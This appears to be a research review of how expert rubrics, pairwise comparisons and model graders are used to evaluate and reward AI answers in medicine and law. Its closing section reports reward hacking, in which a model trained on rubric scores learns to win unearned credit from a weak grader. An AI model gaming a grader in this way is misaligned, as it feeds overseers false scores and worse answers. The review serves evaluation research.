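Nagl gives an example from 1968, when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a rubric. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades, and the study found the same figure. Averaging can therefore make grades given without a rubric look as reliable as results from the best comparative judgement studies.

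Agreement between two individuals also needs a correction for chance. In HealthBench, physicians mark criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who marked at random at that rate would agree on

$$p_e = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$$

of cases. Their actual agreement was 77.5%, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. A choice between two answers has a chance agreement of only 50% if each is equally likely to win.

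| Study | Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does the answer meet the criterion? | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Which medical answer is better? | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| *MedSonor* | Which medical answer is better, or is it a tie? | 59.6% | 33–50% | 0.19–0.39 |

MedSonor's chance agreement depends on how often physicians called a tie. It would be 50% if they never did, and 33% if they used all three options equally often.

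After the correction, agreement on the rubric marks is no longer higher than agreement on the choices that Lyu and colleagues collected. With a kappa of 0.36, the average mark of ten physicians would have a reliability of about 0.85, and the average of five about 0.74. These estimates assume that disagreements are independent errors.

The German clinical questions show the effect of chance within a single study. Physicians agreed on 80.1 to 89.1% of the answers, depending on which model had written them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.555 to 0.656. Raw agreement and kappa differed most for the two models that were right only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. With so few correct answers, two physicians would agree on roughly three-quarters of all answers by chance.

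Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one label is so common. Prevalence-adjusted kappa instead assumes 50% chance agreement for every yes-or-no judgment. With this measure, HealthBench's figure would be 0.55 and Lyu and colleagues' would stay at 0.40, so agreement would again be higher for rubrics. But ordinary kappa is more informative for an audit, because a rater who marks every criterion as met without reading the answers would score zero.

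No formula can correct for differences in the answers themselves. If each expert independently picks the better answer with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The experts agree 56% of the time when the answers are close in quality and $p$ is 0.67, and 82% of the time when one answer is plainly worse and $p$ is 0.9. The people who checked LegalRewardBench's pairs agreed 83.9% of the time without ties, but its developers had already removed the close calls.

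Ratings have a similar problem. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* distinguishes between how close raters' scores are and how well raters can tell better answers from worse ones. If all the answers are good, raters may give nearly identical scores and still have low reliability, because there is little difference to detect. In that study, individual scores had low chance-corrected agreement, but on the English answers every rater ranked the three models in the same order for empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation. Experts who disagree about single answers may therefore still agree about which model is best.

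A fair comparison would also count the same kinds of disagreement under both formats. An expert who compares two answers has to decide what matters, how much it matters and whether each answer does it well. A physician who marks a HealthBench criterion decides only the last of these. Pairwise preferences are therefore best compared with the rubrics in Shah and colleagues' study, whose authors decided independently what mattered and how much. Those rubrics ordered about 69 to 79% of pairs the same way, close to the 70% agreement that Lyu and colleagues found for direct comparisons. This is weak evidence because the materials were very different, but it suggests that much of the agreement between experts marking the same rubric comes from letting one author decide what counts.

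### Agreement on a shared cue

Experts can also agree because they rely on the same superficial feature. Suppose two physicians each independently choose the longer answer on 44% of pairs and guess at random on the rest. They will both follow length on about 19% of pairs, where they will always agree, and they will agree on half of the other 81%. That makes about 60% agreement overall, the same as in MedSonor, even though neither physician has judged the medical content. Nothing indicates that MedSonor's physicians did this, but we can't rule it out from their agreement rate.

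If developers drop rubric criteria because experts disagree about them, they may keep criteria that are easy to check and lose more important ones. For example, two markers will readily agree on whether an answer mentions seeing a doctor, because they only need to find the words, but they may disagree on whether the advice is urgent enough for the patient's symptoms.

Measuring agreement separately on pairs of answers of similar length would show whether experts still agree when they can't rely on length. With rubrics, researchers could add the right keywords to an answer that gives poor advice. If the experts all still mark the criterion as met, their agreement is little evidence of the advice's quality.

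## Can a model grader stand in for the experts?

The best recent graders mark medical criteria about as accurately as a single physician, so developers can use them to extend an expert audit to far more answers than experts could read. But graders are worse than experts at choosing between whole answers, and their errors can all be in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. Researchers have also tested graders mostly on ordinary answers, not on answers from models trained to score well. This evidence applies to reward models that are graders, but not to those that output a single number.

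### Why rubric audits rely on graders

Experts write a rubric once, but someone has to mark every new answer against it. Akyürek and colleagues ran 20 chatbots through PRBench three times each. PRBench has 19,356 criteria, so this required about 1.16 million marks. At 30 seconds per mark, experts would have needed nearly 10,000 hours. A rubric-based reward can require even more, because it scores new answers throughout training.

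To test whether a model grader can stand in for experts, researchers compare its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, follows HealthBench's procedure, which treats an expert's mark as the correct label and the grader's mark as a prediction. Another group of experts can also supply the predictions, so the macro-F1 scores of graders and experts are directly comparable.

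### The HealthBench and PRBench checks

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. A rough calculation from their other figures puts the macro-F1 between two physicians at about 0.68, if two physicians mark each case, split on 22.5% of cases and mark criteria as met 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted a physician's marks about as well as another physician would.

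This is a low standard for finding bad answers, because the same figures imply that when one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time.

A grader can also have high overall agreement with physicians while missing many unmet criteria. For example, with 77% of criteria met, a grader that recognised 95% of the met criteria but only 70% of the unmet ones would agree with physicians 89% of the time. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate graders on 6,853 HealthBench marks and reported agreement separately for "met" and "not met".

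For PRBench, two experts and three candidate graders marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.605 with the experts, o4-mini had 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.535, compared with 0.589 between the experts. The experts had a slightly higher macro-F1, at 0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1 and 0.801 for o4-mini. The differences between the experts and the two better graders are too small to show which is more accurate. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less. They also pooled law and finance, so a grader could do worse in law without this being visible in the results.

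### Graders that choose between answers

*ResearchQA* tested a grader in both formats. Its 31 annotators, mostly PhD students, rated how fully an answer covered each rubric item, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely), and also chose between pairs of answers. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, gave an average coverage rating that differed from theirs by only 0.11 points. But it rated items as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. The averages were close because it also gave more low ratings. If items had been graded only as completely covered or not, the grader would have passed about twice as many as the experts.

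When GPT-4.1-mini just picked the better answer, it agreed with the experts' usual choice 71% of the time. Combining its choice with its coverage ratings raised this to 74%, compared with 84% agreement among experts, so the rubrics closed only about a quarter of the gap. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the rubric items and one of the two answers in each pair, so another grader's results might differ.

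OpenAI tested a grader on longer professional work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared AI models' work with that of human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also built a grader based on GPT-5. They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If $H$ is the professional's score and $A$ the grader's, their agreement is the average of

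$$1 - |H - A|$$

The grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap understates the difference in accuracy, because the professionals' own mistakes lower both figures. If there are no ties, one piece of work is always better, and everyone's mistakes are independent, two professionals who are each right 82% of the time would agree about 71% of the time. A grader that agreed with them 66% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, which is eight points below the professionals.

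The grader also agreed less with professionals when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. But strong work is also harder to tell apart from an expert's, and professionals agreed less with each other about it. Either way, the grader was least reliable on the models that developers would most want to evaluate. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of the grader's technical limits and don't consider it a full substitute for professionals.

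### What newer graders achieve

The graders in these checks date from 2025. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models as graders on 79 HealthBench conversations adapted to Japan's health system. Two physicians marked an AI model's answer to each question, and the researchers, some of them physicians, settled the disagreements. Against the resulting 997 labels, Claude Opus 5.5 scored a balanced F1 (a measure similar to macro-F1) of 0.850. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.851, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.795. The physicians scored only 0.756 when compared with each other.

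All nine grader configurations therefore seem to beat the physicians, but the comparison favours the graders because it scores them against the settled labels and scores each physician against a colleague's unsettled marks. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. On the other 24.4%, the settled label had to match one of the two physicians. If the researchers left the agreed marks alone, physicians matched the settled labels on about 88% of criteria on average (75.6% plus half of 24.4%). The best grader matched about 85%, judging from its kappa of 0.70, so the graders' apparent lead disappears on this measure. The physicians' figure is somewhat flattering, though, since their own marks helped produce the labels.

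*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. The researchers compared their grader, gpt-oss-120b, with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two. A fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. On 1,296 marks of answers about laboratory reports, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904.

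| Study | Grader | Grader's F1 against experts | Experts' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | about 0.68 (estimated) |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| Zhao and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.756 |

The graders' scores are higher where the experts' are higher, except in the last row, where the two were measured differently. This suggests that the criteria affect agreement at least as much as the choice of grader does. Zhao and colleagues' physicians wrote narrow criteria and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. By contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria, and the models labelled about 70% as calling for a value judgment. Even within Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the grader's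 macro-F1 was 0.968 on calculations but 0.848 on whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians also agreed least on that question.

Two other recent checks report high agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave the same mark as trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. This raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each mark was, and the answers all came from one model, GLM-5. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, compared three graders with a panel of physicians using Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is more reliable than kappa when one label is much more common. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians was 0.920 on absence criteria but only 0.768 on presence criteria, because the physicians gave credit more readily.

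### Changing the rubric

Developers can raise a grader's agreement with people by changing how they present the rubric. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 different versions of the rubrics for student essays and chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the models' scores under each version agreed with the same existing human scores.

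Examples and extra context usually helped GPT-4o. On one essay question, its agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.439 when it scored all the criteria together to 0.554 when it scored them separately with examples and context. But the same additions lowered Llama's agreement on that criterion from 0.547 to 0.507.

Marking each criterion separately mattered most for the instruction-following answers, where it raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.167 to 0.464. When GPT-4o marked all the criteria together, it answered "yes" too often. Graders in HealthBench and PRBench already mark one criterion at a time.

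Even so, GPT-4o agreed with people better, at 0.536, when it gave each instruction-following answer a single overall score. One possible reason is that the researchers added up the separate marks with equal weights, while people may care much more about some instructions than others. The results come from older models and tasks outside medicine and law, so they are better evidence that presentation matters than evidence of which presentation to use.

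GPT-4o also ranked essays similarly under two quite different rubrics. On one essay question, tau between its two rankings was at least 0.75, compared with 0.59 for the human rankings. Different people applied the two rubrics, which would lower the human figure. But GPT-4o may also have formed an overall impression of each essay and let it influence the scores on every criterion. If a grader does this, its scores would change too little when experts change what a rubric rewards.

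A clear rubric can also make graders agree with each other. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had models grade the severity of errors in clinical notes. Without a rubric, two generations of the same model family had a kappa of only 0.177. With a written severity rubric, two graders from different families reached 0.662, although both became stricter. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right, so a clinician checked 12 severity grades, agreeing with nine and differing by one grade on the other three. This is encouraging, but 12 cases are too few to show how often the graders misjudge a serious error.

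### Why equal agreement is not enough

A grader can agree with experts as much as they agree with each other because the experts' agreement is low. Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics for their clinical notes. For the last three versions of the software, tau between the model's and clinicians' rankings was 0.42 to 0.46, slightly above the 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. The model's rubrics may have improved, as Shah and colleagues argue, but agreement between clinicians had also dropped by then, as the notes approached full marks, which made it easier to match.

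A grader can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. Suppose an answer meets 50 of 100 criteria. An expert misjudges 12 of the 100, half in each direction, and still awards 50 marks. A grader also misjudges 12, but always by giving credit the answer hasn't earned, so it awards 62. If their mistakes are independent, the grader and the expert agree on about 79% of criteria, the same rate as two such experts. Averaging many experts' marks would cancel most of their errors, but averaging many runs of this grader would still give 62.

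A model grader's bias would change the ranking if it added more marks to long answers, but not if it added 12 marks to every answer. Agreement with experts may not reveal a bias towards long answers if the experts share it, as some of the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have done.

Graders' biases also vary from task to task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five clinical tasks. They counted two scores as agreeing if the scores were close, usually within 10% of the scale. The best grader for each task agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other on three tasks, but less often on two. On decisions about managing patients, for example, the best grader agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other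 95% of the time. On a set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, but Claude and GPT-5 did so on only 28 to 30%.

On difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians gave an average score of 88%, while GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 77% and Claude 71%. Averaging the three models' scores wouldn't remove this bias, because the result is 76%, still well below the physicians' score. Claude gave the lowest scores on these cases but gave higher scores than physicians on emergency cases. A developer who measured Claude's bias on one task and applied the same correction to the other would make the second set of scores worse.

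Buckley and colleagues found that a little expert data can correct much of this. They trained Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On the journal cases, the model's agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%, equal to the physicians' agreement with each other. Adding five scored examples to the prompt instead was less reliable and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. The trained grader also learns the physicians' biases, so its scores can't show whether the physicians' standard is right.

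A good average across criteria can also hide poor performance on a few important ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the graders helped little. It therefore recommends validating each criterion separately. An audit would need to check a grader on enough answers with a wrong dose or an invented citation, even if such errors are rare in the full set.

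A model grader can apply a criterion correctly and still produce a useless score if the criterion is bad. Hisada and colleagues tested 54 answers to a Brazilian question about chest pain, using a directly translated rubric that gave nine points for the emergency number. The grader correctly gave no answer those points because the rubric required a Brazilian number, which made the score useless for patients in Japan. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's, 119, the points went to 48 of the answers.

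The largest gap in the evidence concerns answers that developers have selected or trained for high scores. The checks described here used ordinary answers. Suppose a grader wrongly gives credit for an unmet criterion 5% of the time. If a chatbot writes 16 answers that all fail the criterion, and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets undeserved credit is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

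If the answers are otherwise equal, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring one will keep an answer with undeserved credit 56% of the time. Training can make the problem worse, because the chatbot can learn which kinds of answer the grader overrates. To measure the grader's error rate on the answers that matter, experts need to mark a fresh sample of those that score highest after selection or training.

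## What do expert rubrics leave out?

Expert rubrics can miss errors that nobody foresaw, qualities that experts recognise but can't list, and sound answers that take an unexpected route. They can also give too little weight to what matters most. The size of these gaps is mostly unknown, because the usual checks cover only the criteria already in the rubric. The evidence concerns rubrics and the people or graders who apply them, and includes no direct tests of reward models. But a reward model that marks answers with a rubric will have the same gaps.

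### Four kinds of gap

The simplest coverage gap is an error the rubric's writer didn't foresee, like the paracetamol overdose in the fever example. The same thing may have happened in a Polish study that Nagl describes. AI models wrote three judgments for the entrance exam to Poland's public-procurement appeals board, and the examining committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. A grader with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The criteria may not have covered the errors, or the grader may have overlooked them.

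Rubrics also leave out qualities that experts recognise but can't list. Two appeal briefs might cite the same cases and make the same arguments, and so meet the same criteria. A judge may still find one more persuasive because it opens with its strongest point and concedes a weak one. Adding the criterion "the brief is persuasive" would hardly help, because markers would disagree about which briefs met it.

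A rubric can also allow for only one route to a good answer. One of PRBench's legal questions concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his driveway and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. The rubric, published by Akyürek and colleagues, gives 10 points for citing the case *Glik v. Cunniffe*. It labels any mention of certain other defences, including the suppression of evidence, "critically detrimental" and deducts 8 to 10 points. The rubric's author may have wanted to discourage a generic list of defences. But if the police took the phone unlawfully, a lawyer might reasonably try to have the video excluded, and an answer that proposed this would lose points.

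Wrong weights are a gap in a looser sense, because the rubric includes the criterion but gives it too few or too many points. Suppose a rubric about chest pain offers 50 points, of which 5 are for telling the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets every other criterion scores 90%. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark that generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticises HealthBench because its physicians set weights without explaining why one item matters more than another.

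### Can any list be complete?

Sadler (2009) argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that criteria fixed in advance can't fully capture the quality of open-ended work such as essays and clinical consultations. Any list is a selection from a larger pool of possible criteria. Published marking schemes for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from them had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some essays will therefore be unusually good or bad in a way the marker's list doesn't cover.

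Markers often notice features that the rubric doesn't list. If students were promised that only the listed criteria would count, a marker can't openly give credit for anything else. According to Sadler, many markers who trust their overall impression adjust the marks on the listed criteria until the total matches it. If experts do this when they mark AI answers, their rubric scores partly reflect their overall preferences. Yes-or-no criteria about specific facts leave less room for such adjustments than the broad scales Sadler had in mind.

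Markers may also recognise qualities they can't put into words, because they learned them through experience. And even a complete list could give the wrong total, because adding up points ignores how features interact. An answer might earn points for suggesting ibuprofen for a sore knee and more points for telling the patient to keep taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Each piece of advice can be reasonable alone, but together they can cause serious bleeding. Six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact, and typical marking schemes have no way to score any of these interactions.

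Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with university teachers, so it doesn't show how often these problems change a grade. Sadler was also writing about lists for a whole class of work, whereas experts write PRBench's and HealthBench's rubrics mostly for single tasks, which should leave fewer gaps. The argument doesn't apply to tasks whose quality depends entirely on agreed measures. A rubric can probably capture everything that matters about a dose calculation or a filing deadline, but probably not about a trial strategy.

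More recent work on AI suggests that people can't finish a list of criteria before they see some answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria, a problem the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs people saw. A rubric may therefore fit the models whose answers its author had read and miss a newer model's mistakes.

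### Revising the rubric

One defense of rubrics is that experts can revise them. Nagl recommends that an examiner who finds a defect during grading issue a new version and regrade every affected answer. Regrading takes little effort with a model grader. A pairwise preference is harder to correct because it comes without reasons.

This is a good reason to prefer rubrics for finding and fixing faults, but revision helps only with gaps that someone notices and can describe. For other gaps, Nagl suggests letting an examiner award a small overall component, perhaps up to a tenth of the points, for a sound solution that the rubric didn't anticipate, provided the examiner gives a written reason. This would recognise some unexpected strengths, but a tenth of the points can't make up for a rubric that gives no credit for most of a sound answer.

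### Why the usual checks miss gaps

PRBench's 93.9% approval rate can't show whether criteria are missing, because the experts judged each listed criterion separately. If someone had deleted half of the criteria at random before this check, the rate would have stayed about the same. A second expert edited each rubric and could have added criteria, but the 93.9% doesn't measure that step.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and deleted half of the criteria in each. They then measured quality with the content validity ratio, an older statistic from personnel testing. If $n$ of $N$ panel members call a criterion essential, its ratio is

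$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five panel members, a criterion that four of them call essential has a ratio of 0.6. The average ratio stayed about as high after the deletions. GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, but human panels would probably give the same result, because removing criteria at random doesn't make the remaining ones less essential. The number of criteria fell, but only someone with the complete rubric could tell from the count that some were missing.

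High agreement between markers has the same limit, because two physicians can agree on every line of a rubric that doesn't mention the overdose.

### Do the weights reflect what matters?

Aich and colleagues also compared the rubrics' weights with the simulated panel's votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could calculate a correlation, it was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. Some of these results are probably noise, because the rubrics seem to have had only about 15 criteria each, and with so few, chance could make many weak correlations negative. The average correlation is more informative. It was 0.195, so experts' weights seem to follow only loosely what the panel considered essential, though language models playing experts may misjudge what is essential.

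The researchers also calculated that an answer could fail the essential criterion with the smallest weight, satisfy every other criterion, and still keep 95.0% of its score on average. The figure is high partly because the rubrics are long. The panel called so many criteria essential that together they carried 83.5% of the total weight, so the least important of them was bound to carry little. The figure would be more worrying if it applied to criteria that all experts put first.

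One remedy is larger weights, and another is a rule that strong points can't compensate for a serious failure. Sadler describes a conjunctive rule, under which work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a particular grade, and *ClinConsensus* uses a version with thresholds. Such a rule would stop good organisation from making up for missing emergency advice. But if it covered minor criteria too, an excellent answer could fail over a detail.

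### How much do rubrics cover?

To measure what a rubric leaves out, researchers need a more complete list to compare it with. Usually the closest they have is an expert's rubric, so their studies mostly show what language models miss when they write rubrics. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested this on four legal tasks from mergers-and-acquisitions work, each with 5 to 17 source documents. Senior practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria per task, such as that the summary must state the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

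GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract provisions or following one company across documents. It produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. That many criteria are impractical for marking an answer. When an automatic ranking chose the best 60, coverage fell to 34.9%, but a ranking that could see the experts' list kept the full 87.6% with 60. The automatic ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others in the pool, so an important but unusual requirement could easily rank near the bottom.

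During development, each new kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. Experts might also benefit from searching in a new way. For example, a second lawyer who starts from the contract's obligations may find more gaps than one who rereads the first lawyer's list.

These figures depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of whether two criteria meant the same thing, which no person checked. The study also treated the experts' lists as complete, so if the model proposed a valuable criterion that the experts had overlooked, it counted as a failed match. The hundreds of unmatched candidates could therefore include criteria that experts leave out, but other experts would need to review them to find out.

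### Sound answers that nobody planned for

There is even less evidence on alternative solutions. In the review of legal grading, Nagl found no automatic grader that researchers had tested on defensible alternatives or on follow-on errors, where later reasoning is wrong only because it builds on an earlier mistake. German examination law forbids examiners from counting the earlier mistake twice. Nagl also lists pairwise comparison as untested on alternatives, so its advantage here is plausible but unproven.

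Adding alternatives to a rubric can be difficult. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who gives a well-argued "no" never reaches B. If the total stays at 10, that candidate can score at most 40%. If the total drops to 4, a much shorter answer can earn full marks. Even if the rubric allows B to be marked "not applicable", the examiner still has to decide what counts as equal work on the two routes.

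One result suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Nagl describes a grader that compared German case solutions with a reference solution and ten general criteria. Its marks agreed well with the average of three human graders, but the largest disagreements were over presentation and over results that candidates had reached by other lines of reasoning. To test for the problem directly, Nagl proposes changing one decision in a real answer to a defensible alternative, making the later steps consistent with it, and checking whether the answer keeps its credit.

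### Physicians' opinions and clinical guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench bases its criteria on physicians' opinions instead of stronger clinical evidence. They argue that this can turn the habits of one region or one physician into a standard for everyone, and that HealthBench gives too little attention to neglected tropical diseases. They want developers to link each criterion to a dated version of a clinical guideline, give more weight to recommendations with better evidence, and allow some exceptions based on local circumstances.

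*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that this was only a proposal and nobody ran an evaluation. A later analysis, *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), partly answers the criticism by checking 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, against clinical guidelines. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers inspected the results.

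| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports no consensus or an evidence gap | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria, or 86% after the researchers allowed for errors, so most of these physicians' criteria were more than personal opinion. But guidelines differ between countries, so a criterion supported in one country can be wrong in another. Checking existing criteria also can't reveal missing ones. To find those, researchers would have to check whether the rubric covers each of a guideline's recommendations.

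Some benchmarks already base their rubrics on evidence. Zhao and colleagues, for example, drew their sources from about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents, so anyone who doubts a medical criterion can look up its source. But guidelines would leave gaps too. The 150 non-clinical criteria, about 13% of the total, covered matters such as formatting and asking for context, and a diabetes guideline may not include advice on how a chatbot should respond to one patient's fear of needles.

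### Finding gaps with comparisons

Sadler proposed a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is complete. The tester searches for excellent work that doesn't do well on every criterion, and for work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. If neither search finds any, the list is probably sufficient. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the second search. A language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion, and a second model, without access to the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need. Relevant omissions become new criteria. This is an easy way to find obvious gaps, but it misses problems that the second model can't detect.

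Expert comparisons can reveal gaps in a rubric that nobody has identified. To find them, researchers could choose pairs of answers with equal rubric scores, hide the scores, and have at least two experts independently pick the better answer. If the rubric captured everything that mattered, the experts would have no shared reason to prefer either answer, so they would agree about half the time. With 200 pairs and two experts per pair, the agreement rate would usually fall within about seven percentage points of 50% by chance. Agreement of 70% would therefore be strong evidence that the experts were responding to something not reflected in the scores.

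When experts prefer one of two answers with equal rubric scores, the quality they prefer might not be valuable. They may share a liking for length or neat formatting, as some of JudgmentBench's lawyers may have done, so the two answers should be similar in length and formatting. Someone should also check the rubric marks first, because a grader's mistake can make unequal answers look equal.

The choice of pairs affects what the test can find. If both answers meet the same criteria but experts consistently prefer one, this suggests that the rubric lacks a criterion or has one too coarse to separate a good explanation from a bare mention. If the answers reach the same total by meeting different criteria, the weights may be wrong instead. Pairs with equal scores are less useful for finding sound alternative solutions, because the rubric usually gives those solutions too few points. They are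 easier to find in pairs where experts consistently prefer the lower-scoring answer.

Experts could then explain their choices, and the rubric's writers could turn those explanations into new criteria. The criteria would need testing on new pairs to see whether they captured what the rubric had missed, because the reasons experts give may not be what drove their choices. If experts still agreed with each other but nobody could explain why, the pairs could still be used to audit reward models. A reward model that picked the experts' choice only half the time on these pairs would be missing the same quality as the rubric.

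## Can an answer score well on the rubric without being better?

Yes, a model trained on rubric scores can learn to score higher while its answers get worse by other measures, which is called reward hacking. Sometimes the grader credits criteria that the answer hasn't met. In other cases it applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric doesn't cover what went wrong. The evidence comes directly from rubric-based reward models used in training, but other language models, not experts, usually judged whether the answers got worse. It covers medicine and science but not law.

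### The Scale AI experiment

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* in May 2026. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a machine-generated rubric from the RubricHub collection. They trained the model twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run.

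A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the grader's scores and the panel's came from how they applied the rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

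$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $N_i$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When versions of Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points, so training a larger model didn't prevent the problem.

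A rising rate doesn't by itself mean that false credits became more common. If every 25 steps added 39 points of false credit while genuine gains fell from 61 points to 21, the rate would also rise from 39% to 65%. But other results show that the medical training went wrong. The scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, while the panel's peaked at 0.379 after 250 steps and fell to 0.360 by step 450. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and was 0.316 at step 450.

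### Credit for criteria that were not met

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by what the grader had got wrong.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires an explanation of at least three items, and the answer only mentions several |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the recommendation |
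| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires a particular scan, and the answer recommends "further tests" |

The last example is invented, because the published descriptions of that mistake leave out the medical details. The most common fault, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer with only one of two required elements. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by giving each element its own criterion, as PRBench's rules require.

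GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, although the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Such a large difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary validation against 3,220 marks by medical experts, where GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2.

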